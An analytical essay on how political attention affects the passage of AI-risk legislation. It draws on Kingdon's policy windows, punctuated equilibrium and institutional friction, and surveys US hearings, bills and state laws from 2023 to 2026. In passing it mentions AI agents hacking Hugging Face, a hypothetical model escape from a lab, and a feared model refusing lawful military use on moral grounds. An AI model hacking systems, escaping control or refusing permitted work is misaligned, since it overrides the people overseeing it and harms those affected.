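Attention multiplies the value of a bill when it comes from the people whose votes would pass it. Forty sympathetic members of a minority may give many speeches and barely change the bill's chance of passing. A donor might do more by funding efforts to win over members of the majority, or to improve the text for a later Congress, than by making existing supporters louder.

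### Recognising a window in time

Analysts can easily explain a new law by saying that a window was open, and a failed bill by saying that it was closed. Mucciaroni discusses the criticism that Kingdon's model labels events without explaining them, and that it explains when policies change better than why. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who study and develop the theory, complain that researchers share its vocabulary but not always its definitions, so two analysts could look at the same month in Congress and disagree about whether a window was open. This is a serious objection for donors, who must spend money before they know the outcome. Advocates who saw a window in the burst of congressional interest in AI in 2023 and 2024, for example, did not get a major federal law.

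People can observe much of what makes a policy window before they know the result. Budget deadlines, elections and the expiry of laws are scheduled in advance. For other windows, a donor can check the problem, policy and political streams separately by asking whether officials are worried about this particular problem, whether a finished proposal exists, and whether the people who control the votes are open to it. Anyone who applied that test to the Sanders–Casar bill on the day it was unveiled would have found the political stream weak.

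The criminal justice case partly supports the reply. In 2014 the funder identified a policy window and attributed it to tight state budgets, low crime and conservative interest, which made the judgement possible to check later. One reader of the critique thought the window had closed around 2020, when rising crime weakened support on the right. By contrast, Schiff wrote of AI that "the policy window is not yet closed" without giving a date or condition that would show when it had. Such a judgement can hardly be proved wrong, so it is of little use for timing a grant.

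Donors who check the streams still can't tell how long they will stay together, and the optimism about Congress in 2014 shows that well-informed people can overrate an opening. But donors can act on a probability. Suppose that attention is 1 in an ordinary year and 3 in a window, and that a bill drafted now has a 20 percent chance of meeting a window when it is ready. Expected attention is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so under the third formula drafting the bill is worth 40 percent more than if no window could open. A donor who treated the window as certain would value the work at more than twice the correct figure, while one who ignored windows because nobody can predict them would undervalue it by more than a quarter.

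The probability depends partly on how many kinds of event the proposal could address. Supporters of a bill that requires independent testing of powerful models could present it as a response to a cyberattack, an escape from a laboratory or a scandal about a company's honesty, while supporters of a bill written for one kind of accident have to wait for that accident.

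## Punctuated equilibrium and uneven returns to attention

Policy on most issues barely changes from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain this pattern. Kingdon's streams describe what has to come together before a proposal can pass, while Baumgartner and Jones focus more on how unevenly government responds to pressure. If political attention achieves almost nothing for ten years and then produces a major law, the usual assumption of diminishing returns doesn't hold for it.

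### How policy holds still and then jumps

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe policy monopolies, which are small groups of officials, experts and interest groups that control decisions on a subject. A monopoly can last for decades if the ideas people use to think about the policy (its image) stay favourable and the institution with authority over it (its venue) stays closed to outsiders. Officials who see poverty policy as giving children a fair start, for example, support more generous programmes than those who see it as a government handout. If the institution's rules limit who may take part, its members can dismiss critics as uninformed or irresponsible.

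While the monopoly lasts, negative feedback keeps policy stable, because pressure in one direction provokes pressure in the other. For example, when a congressional committee favours its own constituents too heavily, the rest of the chamber restrains it. Baumgartner and Jones treat this as a form of diminishing returns, caused by growing resistance rather than by earlier efforts using up the best opportunities.

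Rapid change starts when a policy's image or the venue where it is decided shifts. Opponents may find a venue that the monopoly doesn't control. In the campaign against tobacco, Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories and others copied them, leading to a settlement that cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

A new image can change decisions even if nobody learns anything new, because people attend to only a few aspects of a complex issue at a time. Suppose a legislator rates nuclear power at +8 for cheapness and −6 for safety. If cheapness gets 90 percent of the weight, the overall rating is +6.6. If a campaign raises the weight on safety to 70 percent, the overall rating falls to −1.8, even though the legislator's ratings for cheapness and safety haven't changed.

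Positive feedback then takes over, and each change makes the next more likely. Politicians copy what seems to be succeeding, just as campaign donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win. Baumgartner and Jones compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's examples of critical mass, in which a few people clapping soon stop if nobody joins in, but the whole audience applauds if enough people do. Baumgartner and Jones think negative and positive feedback do not operate on the same issue at the same time. On their account, returns diminish in the long quiet periods and increase in the short bursts.

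### Civilian nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones gave nuclear power its own chapter in the 1993 book that set out the theory. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, they recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Congress had opened the technology to industry in 1954, and the government protected private investment with guaranteed contracts and other subsidies, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*.

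From 1947 until the mid-1970s, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dominated the nuclear programme and worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran it. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), the committee was aggressive and expansionist, and the public learned of many basic decisions only after officials had made them behind closed doors. Jones and Baumgartner argue that such groups filter out information. People who saw nuclear power as scientific progress could treat evidence against it as irrelevant.

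By the mid-1970s the public was just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. According to a history quoted by Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, public interest groups and supporters of competing energy sources added to the criticism during the energy shortages of 1973 and 1974, and Congress pressed for a broader energy research agency to replace the commission. By the same account, reformers first had to weaken the Joint Committee, which had traditionally obstructed any reorganisation that might slow atomic development. In a 1991 article quoted in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that such changes of venue can lead to "dramatic reversals in policy outcomes".

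The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, after Congress had abolished the commission and the Joint Committee, so it can't explain why the monopoly collapsed. The theory may still overstate the role of image and venue in the industry's decline. Construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly, and utilities would have cancelled some reactors for those reasons alone.

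In 1960, a powerful congressional committee was devoted to nuclear power, and its main aim was to expand the industry. Counting its attention as a resource in an estimate of how neglected reactor safety was would have made safety look well served. The attention also didn't secure nuclear power's future. The Bulletin's article explains that the committee worked largely outside legislation, so no law committed the country to nuclear power as its main source of electricity.

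### Institutional friction

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, attribute much of this pattern to institutional friction, the rules, veto points and costs that stop attention from turning into policy until pressure is high. A legislature has to notice a problem, gather information, reach agreement and carry out what it has agreed. Their simplest formula for an institution with such costs is:

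R = βS − C

S is the strength of the signal that reaches the institution, β is the benefit of responding to each unit of it, C is the cost of acting, and R is the response. Suppose β is 0.5 and C is 10. A signal of 10 produces no response. Doubling the signal to 20 still produces none, because the benefit only equals the cost. Doubling it again to 40 produces a response of 10.

Jones and colleagues compare politics to earthquakes. Friction holds the earth's plates together while pressure builds, and then they slip suddenly. Their example is Social Security, the US system of old-age pensions. After Congress amended it in 1939, two presidents urged further reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and committees in both chambers held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 and 17 in 1943, but for a decade Congress passed only two very minor changes. Then in 1950 it raised benefits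 by 77 percent and covered many more people. Spending on the programme had grown by 3 percent the year before, and it grew by 25 percent and then 37 percent in the next two years.

An estimator who counted bills would have called Social Security reform crowded in 1941 and much more neglected in 1943. They could not have told from either count that the law was still years away.

To find out whether this was typical, Jones and colleagues compared 15 datasets on American elections, the stock market, news coverage, congressional hearings, laws, executive orders and budgets. For policy, they mostly pooled the yearly percentage changes in each topic. They then measured kurtosis, which is higher when a distribution has many tiny and extreme changes but few moderate ones. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A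 normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose one budget rises or falls by 5 percent every year for a century, going up as often as down. Its yearly percentage changes have a kurtosis of 1. A second budget stays the same in 96 years, rises by 25 percent in two and falls by 25 percent in two. Its changes have the same variance as the first budget's, but their kurtosis is 25.

The table gives some of the real figures. The last column describes how quickly large increases become rarer with size, so a lower figure means extreme jumps are more common. Jones and colleagues calculated it differently for elections, markets and budgets, so those figures are not comparable with the rest.

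| Data | Kurtosis | Steepness of the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| House elections | 3.7 | not comparable |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 | not comparable |
| Stock market | 7.6 | not comparable |
| New York Times stories | 10.2 | 0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.507 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.448 |
| Budget outlays, 1800–1994 | 59.6 | not comparable |
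| Budget authority, 1947–2000 | 85.3 | not comparable |

Every kurtosis is above 3. Jones and colleagues expected kurtosis to be higher where acting is harder, and broadly it is, rising from elections and news through hearings and laws to budgets. But hearings have a higher kurtosis than laws, although a committee can hold a hearing far more easily than Congress can pass a law. Executive orders also don't fit the expected ranking.

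Jones and colleagues removed changes of more than 1,000 percent, but a few extreme values can still distort kurtosis, so they trust the last column more. In that column, news is the steadiest, followed by hearings, executive orders and laws, as they predicted. The comparison between hearings and laws, which matters most for political attention, therefore depends on the choice of measure. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) provide some support from abroad, having found that friction increased along the policy process in Belgium and Denmark as well as the United States.

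On either measure, hearings change much less smoothly than news coverage. Political attention is thus an intermediate stage with obstacles before and after it. A campaign that gets heavy news coverage may not get a hearing, and one that gets several hearings may not get a law. A sudden rise in hearings is weak evidence both that a field has gained resources and that it is about to succeed.

Cascades such as bandwagons and fads produce the same mixture of calm and sudden change as friction, and Jones and colleagues concede that their method can't easily separate the two causes. Walgrave and Vliegenthart found in *Why are policy agendas punctuated* that friction and cascades each contributed independently to this pattern in Belgium. If friction is the main obstacle, advocates may have to keep up the pressure for years, whereas a cascade might start from a few early successes.

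### Whether attention predicts laws and spending

The kurtosis figures don't show whether more hearings on an issue lead to more laws about it, because the researchers pooled the topics and studied each stage separately. More direct tests have mixed results. *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium* (DeGolia 2014) reports that the attention Congress gives an issue broadly matches the policy it produces on it. But this is a correlation, and the plan to pass a law may have produced the attention, since committees often hold hearings on bills that party leaders already intend to pass.

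The link from public concern to hearings is less consistent. For many issues, DeGolia found no strong or significant correlation between the share of people who named the issue as the country's most important problem and its share of hearings. Concern about energy correlated with hearings on the economy (0.49) but had no significant relationship with hearings on the environment. Attention may spill over in this way because legislators connect the two subjects, or because what they learn about one helps with the other. For example, someone who knows enough to write a law on air pollution can write one on water pollution with less effort.

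Friction should weaken the connection further at later stages. In a paper included in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson propose that the public's priorities will be more visible in institutions with less friction. If they are right, a donor will overestimate how much public concern affects laws if they judge by its effect on hearings.

Delays also make null results hard to interpret. In the 1940s Congress held hearings on Social Security without passing a major law. After the 1950 law, spending grew for years whether or not Congress held more hearings, much as federal spending on crime did in the 1990s. A researcher who compared attention and spending year by year might find no relationship in either case, even if earlier attention had been necessary for the programme to exist.

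### The value of four more hearings

An S-shaped curve is a simple way to represent a threshold. Suppose that a bill's chance of passing depends on h, the number of hearings Congress has held on the subject:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 20)/4))

The chance rises slowly at first, steeply around 20 hearings, and slowly again as it approaches certainty. The table shows how much four more hearings would raise the chance at three points on this curve. The last column gives the gains an estimator would predict from the first increase alone, assuming logarithmic returns.

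| Hearings so far | Chance now | Chance after four more | Gain | Gain predicted from logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 18 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 32 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 0.5 points |

At 18 hearings, the estimator would undervalue the next four by a factor of nearly 30. On this curve, the total number of hearings so far is a poor guide to the value of additional ones. An issue with 32 hearings has had eight times as much attention as an issue with 4, but four more hearings are worth the same to both.

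The numbers are invented, and a real bill's chance of becoming law might never approach 100%. If the president had a 50% chance of vetoing it, every gain in the table would be half as large, but the curve would still be steepest at 20 hearings.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, which is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an issue has had 8 hearings, and a donor thinks the steepest point is equally likely to be at 10, 20, 30 or 40. On average across those possibilities, four more hearings would add about 8 percentage points to the chance of passing. If the donor remained equally uncertain, each further set of four would add between 8 and 10 points until the issue reached 36 hearings. Returns would then be roughly constant, so the donor could infer very little about the value of more attention from the amount an issue had already received.

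That result depends on how uncertain the threshold is. A donor who knew that the threshold was near 20 would have good reason to fund an issue with 18 hearings ahead of one with 4. Once attention has passed every plausible threshold, returns diminish, which is the assumption behind neglectedness estimates.

### Solar power as a comparison

Solar power is Feng's main example of a crowded field where more investment may still do more good. A standard neglectedness estimate would favour geothermal energy, which gets less money. Feng thinks that would be a mistake, because investment in solar helps build the storage, grid connections and charging stations that make further solar power more useful. Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience.

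Feng applies the same reasoning to politics. Feng lists passing legislation among the projects that need a large investment before they produce any benefit. Feng also thinks some standards, including AI safety laws, become more effective as more places adopt them.

Record investment in solar power and its still small share of the world's electricity are weak evidence of increasing returns. They show that solar has room to grow, but the next dollar could do less than the last. Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve over time simply because investors spend more each year. Falling costs are better evidence, since they mean that one buyer's spending makes the next buyer's panels cheaper.

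Solar panels also keep working after investors lose interest, whereas attention fades. Suppose the issue in the example above has had 18 hearings, but a new Congress remembers or cares about only 8. The bill's chance of passing falls from 38 percent to 5 percent, and the next four hearings would raise it by 7 percentage points instead of 24. The comparison with solar is therefore stronger for laws, which stay in force until somebody repeals them, than for the hearings that come before them.

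### Dates, measurements and reversals

Punctuated equilibrium describes how often large changes happen but doesn't predict when the next one will come. DeGolia thinks research on the theory strongly rebuts methods that assume such predictions are possible. Jones and colleagues accept this limit and point out that geophysicists can't predict a particular earthquake either, although earthquakes as a whole follow a regular pattern.

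A donor can use this pattern without knowing when the large changes will come. If a large change comes in 4 years out of 100, as in the second budget above, a five-year grant has an 18 percent chance of coinciding with at least one. A donor who made such grants on ten unrelated issues would have an 87 percent chance of coinciding with at least one change. Cascades would lower that figure, because large changes on different issues would tend to come together. A donor interested only in AI can't spread grants across issues, and may need to fund AI work for much longer than five years.

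Other critics focus on the data. Much of the evidence comes from the Policy Agendas Project, which began in the United States in the early 1990s and now has counterparts in many other countries. Its researchers sort hearings, laws and other government activity by topic. Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, question what the project measures, how it measures it and how it explains its findings.

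The 2003 study's measure of lawmaking is the number of laws Congress passed on each topic, so a minor technical change counts as much as the Social Security reform of 1950. The measure also doesn't distinguish laws that expand a programme from laws that cut it. The average was only about 18 laws per topic per year, and a quiet topic that went from two laws to six would register as a threefold increase. Some of the apparent bursts in attention and lawmaking may therefore be fluctuations in small numbers.

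Jones (2015) responded to the review in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Projects as measurement systems*. As a measurement system, the project can help researchers track how much activity a topic receives, even if they need other data to find out what the activity achieved. Budget data also partly address the criticism. They record dollars, so a large change counts for more than a small one, and they have the highest kurtosis in the study. Extreme changes in policy are thus not just a product of counting laws and hearings.

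Bursts of attention can also reverse policy. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm, like the one that helped build the nuclear industry, from waves of criticism, like the one that later turned the public against it. If the next burst is equally likely to help or harm a cause, making it happen sooner has no expected benefit. Advocates would have to influence its direction, such as by preparing proposals or changing how officials understand the issue.

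Jones and colleagues found that government activity on a topic tended to grow in large jumps but shrink more gradually. Measuring the changes in percentages could exaggerate this difference, since nothing can fall by more than 100 percent while increases have no limit. The researchers reply that the cuts tailed off before reaching that limit, and suggest that groups with an interest in a programme may slow its decline. A burst of attention to AI might therefore create a safety regulator that later governments would find hard to dismantle quickly. It might equally create subsidies for faster AI development, which the companies receiving them would have strong reason to defend.

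## What AI policy from 2023 to 2026 shows

American politicians gave AI a burst of attention in 2023 and a larger one in 2026, so we can now check the three readings against the record. If attention is an input, more of it should bring steady progress, though each further hearing may add a little less than the last. If it is an enabling condition, progress should come only where somebody has a finished proposal and a coalition willing to vote for it. If it is an outcome, attention should rise after advocates spend more, and rise most where they spend the money. Progress here means laws and institutions that make a catastrophe less likely, so a law against deepfake pornography doesn't count.

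### 2023 and 2024: nine forums and 150 bills

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The following year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly argued for government licensing of the most powerful models, and governments met for a summit on AI safety.

The US Senate's main response was a series of private sessions. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. In the autumn it held nine "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Only one of the nine was about safeguarding against AI risks. The others covered topics such as innovation, the workforce, elections and copyright. The group's final roadmap mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", but its largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. Counting all nine forums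 as resources devoted to catastrophic risk would overstate the forum time spent on that risk several times over.

Members of Congress also wrote many AI bills. A September 2024 headline on the website of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gave the number as more than 120. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, which relies on a tracker kept by the Brennan Center for Justice, puts the total for the 2023–24 Congress at more than 150, none of which became law.

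That is hard to call steady progress, but it doesn't refute the view that political attention is an input, because attention can take years to produce results. Congress held hearings on reforming Social Security in the 1940s but did not greatly expand the programme until 1950, so someone judging those hearings in 1947 would have concluded that they had achieved nothing.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that advocates had tried to achieve more than the policy window after ChatGPT allowed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up a lot of goodwill. Only Britain's commitments looked fairly secure.

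Leicht's explanation is partly about timing. Advocates were asking for rules about abilities that models did not yet have, so they had to describe the dangers vividly, and officials remembered those descriptions. Some officials became more alarmed about AI-designed pathogens than the later evidence justified, which hurt the advocates' credibility. Such rules also create paperwork immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see.

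SB 1047 had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could easily accuse of wanting to slow AI down for its own reasons. Most of the bill's critics kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and by the end they knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

This is a version of the enabling-condition reading, but it adds that advocates who use attention too early can make the next window less useful. Leicht would have used the first window to build and protect bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which attracted little opposition and could speak with authority later. The argument depends on risks growing fairly smoothly. If dangerous abilities arrive in sudden jumps, there may be no second window, and Leicht accepts that this would weaken the case for waiting.

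The argument has held up in part. A second window opened. The American institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several of the 2026 federal bills would give it more power. Leicht also expected the opposition to be more effective next time, but California passed a successor to SB 1047 within a year.

### 2025: a hearing on China and laws in two states

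In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". As thezvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened it with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI systems that automate AI research. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. According to Transformer, lawmakers showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

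In the same week, the Senate was considering a measure to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign in support of the measure. The campaign may have drawn attention, but the Senate removed the measure on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Congress enacted very little on AI in 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one AI law by December, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Such trackers can miss clauses inside larger laws. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the annual defence act contained provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

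The states did more. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish documents on their safety practices. It also sets up a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which has similar transparency rules, became law in December.

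SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring outside audits, forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and creating a state board to oversee them. The governor vetoed it and signed the weaker bill a year later. This fits the view that attention produces a law once there is a proposal that the politician who decides will accept.

Later state laws fit the input reading better, because they kept adding requirements. In 2026 Illinois passed a bill requiring audits. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom then signed two more bills in California. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. In two years California went from a veto to disclosure and then to outside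 assessment. Requirements accumulated roughly as one would expect if each year's attention added to the last.

### 2026: alarm, drafts and a voluntary accord

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* portrays Congress as paying little attention to AI between the Senate's private briefings and the Mythos model. That overlooks the June 2025 hearing, but attention did increase after Mythos. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the change most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws.

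In early June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. He had withdrawn the order at the last minute a week earlier. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it, though his adviser David Sacks worked against it. The attention of those three officials thus mattered more to the order than anything a count of hearings or speeches would have recorded.

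In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, required frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, and blocked for three years state laws on the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Many AI safety organisations also opposed the bill, mainly because it would have blocked state laws. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

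The two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. The next step was much slower. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

Alarm had grown by then, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse cites people close to the negotiations who said the resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing a safety bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh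 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

None of this produced a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on 15 September, reported that neither party had united behind a plan. Trump had just called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China. The issue was probably more salient than it had ever been, but several senators said that Republicans, who controlled the Senate's agenda, had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

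Two weeks later, on 29 September, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

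| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow | One |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |

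Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They also observe that within a few months politicians had gone from saying that something should be done to writing detailed bills. In Kingdon's theory, specialists usually prepare proposals before an issue gets attention, but here the attention seems to have sped up the drafting. Legislators' staff did some of the drafting, and their hours are an input in the ordinary sense.

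### Two counts of members of Congress

The January 2026 survey that found roughly 20 members taking AGI seriously used an AI model to score members' public statements on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The model that searched for statements found nothing substantial about AI from 151 members.

The survey names 21 people. Sorting them by its descriptions gives this result:

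| Main concern | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 2 |
| Safety in part | 1 | 2 |
| Winning a race, mainly with China | 1 | 6 |

Awareness of AGI was therefore evenly split between the parties, but concern about safety was not. The numbers are small, and some of the labels are weakly supported. Jill Tokuda's inclusion in the safety group is based on very few statements, and Dan Crenshaw's partial inclusion is based on a podcast from 2023.

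The count of 40 members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026 appears to come from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. This count has a lower threshold than the earlier one, so the two figures do not show that attention doubled in six months. The 40 is also cumulative, so a member who raised the subject once in 2024 still counts, and the total can fall only when members leave Congress.

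The essay that gives the figure of 40 also estimates that the number has doubled about every 5.5 months. That rate can't hold for the whole period, because counting back from 40 gives about a quarter of one member in early 2023, when the essay reports a handful. Growth from five members to 40 in about 40 months is three doublings, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe the recent past. If it continued, there would be about 80 members by early December 2026, compared with about 55 at the slower rate. The hack and the resignation came after the count, so even the higher figure may be too low.

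### Which way the attention points

Neither count shows what members want to do. Members interested in AI may support efforts to reduce catastrophic risk, be indifferent to them, or work against them, and a larger total may hide a change in the proportions of these groups.

Suppose a committee spends 40 hours on AI in one year: 16 on how to reduce catastrophic risk, 20 on other matters such as copyright, and 4 on removing safety rules. The next year it spends 80 hours, with 12, 40 and 28 on the same three topics. Total attention has doubled, but attention that favours reducing the risk has fallen by a quarter. An estimator who treats all 80 hours as an input would report that the problem has become more crowded. One who treats them as an enabling condition that multiplies the results of spending would report that the next dollar does twice as much. If only the favourable hours multiply those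 results, the next dollar does a quarter less.

Something like this happened between 2023 and 2025. Politicians spoke about AI more and more, but according to CSIS, international meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, and the US federal government actively opposed state rules on frontier models. Vice President Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Nobody has measured the hours on each side, so any estimate of how far the favourable share fell is a guess.

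Hearings that look like oversight can also favour AI development. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three beliefs that senators took up from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values against China's. The senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at a later hearing Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among the technology's productive uses.

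The belief that AI development was inevitable affected what senators thought they could do. Blumenthal said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and that the pause some experts wanted was not going to happen.

Leach says the witnesses were overwhelmingly from industry, ten out of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21. Eight were from the technology industry alone and three more combined it with academia or research, so industry's share was between 38 and 52 percent. The analysis also relies on representative quotations instead of counts, so it can't show how much of the 15 hours each belief took up. One witness could support opposite positions. The paper cites Stuart Russell for telling senators that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion, but he had also signed a public call for a six-month pause.

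Senators' remarks at hearings do not reliably predict what they later propose. Blumenthal went on to sponsor a bill with Hawley that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

Competition with China is harder to classify. Johnson used it as an argument against a moratorium, but it was the official subject of the June 2025 hearing, where it gave members a reason to ask whether any country could control such systems. One member, Seth Moulton, proposed an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions. In the first week of December 2026, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. A tracker would record these sessions as AI hearings. Whether they made a catastrophe less likely depends on whether keeping chips from China slows the race or intensifies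 it.

House members sometimes worry about too much caution. An account on Rep. Min's website describes a private House meeting in the spring of 2026 where members raised government data, pornographic deepfakes and energy use. One member feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force.

### How AI bills became partisan

The direction of political attention matters more once it follows party lines, because a change of majority can then reverse it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how this partisan division began in the states. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined four legislative debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

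Early on, neither party was closely identified with AI policy. Legislators could agree on light requirements such as disclosure and consent, and both parties listened to academics. Supporters of a bill could also choose which established policy area to attach it to, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. In Idaho, supporters of a law on algorithms that assess defendants before trial presented it as technology regulation, which avoided a party fight over criminal justice. The cash bail industry helped them because the algorithms threatened its business.

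Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement was false. Republicans may have accepted disclosure rules because they imposed little burden and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats accepted them as a first step towards stricter rules. If so, the agreement would break down when somebody proposed those stricter rules. The evidence is limited because only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, all the laws they studied had passed, and none dealt with catastrophic risk.

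Congress partly followed the same course in 2026. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined Trahan's revised version by December. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Democrats in both chambers put forward their own plans in October, including a framework for catastrophic risks. But some of the strictest ideas kept support from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the three December proposals, is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

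An estimate of attention might therefore need to record party as well as direction. Nine safety-minded members, all in the minority party, have less effect on the agenda than five split between the parties.

### What the record can distinguish

Advances in AI drove attention, funding and policy, so the fact that all three rose together does not show that any of them caused the others. Suppose that each new generation of models leads Congress to hold ten more hearings, donors to give $20 million more and legislators to write five better bills, and that none of these affects the others. After three generations, all three would have risen together, and an analyst could mistakenly conclude that hearings produce bills, that donations produce hearings, or that bills attract donations.

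The actual timing of events also makes the causes of attention hard to separate. Axios noted that Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president said Astra might qualify as AGI. Any increase in attention that week could have come from the senator's announcement, the model's release, or the attack on Hugging Face that Sanders cited.

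Comparing places in the same year removes part of the problem. California and Congress faced the same AI models in 2025, but only California passed a law on frontier AI safety, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. But Democrats control California's government, and a state bill faces fewer obstacles than a federal one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention either. Comparing California's SB 1047 with SB 53 holds the governor constant, but AI progressed for a year between the two bills.

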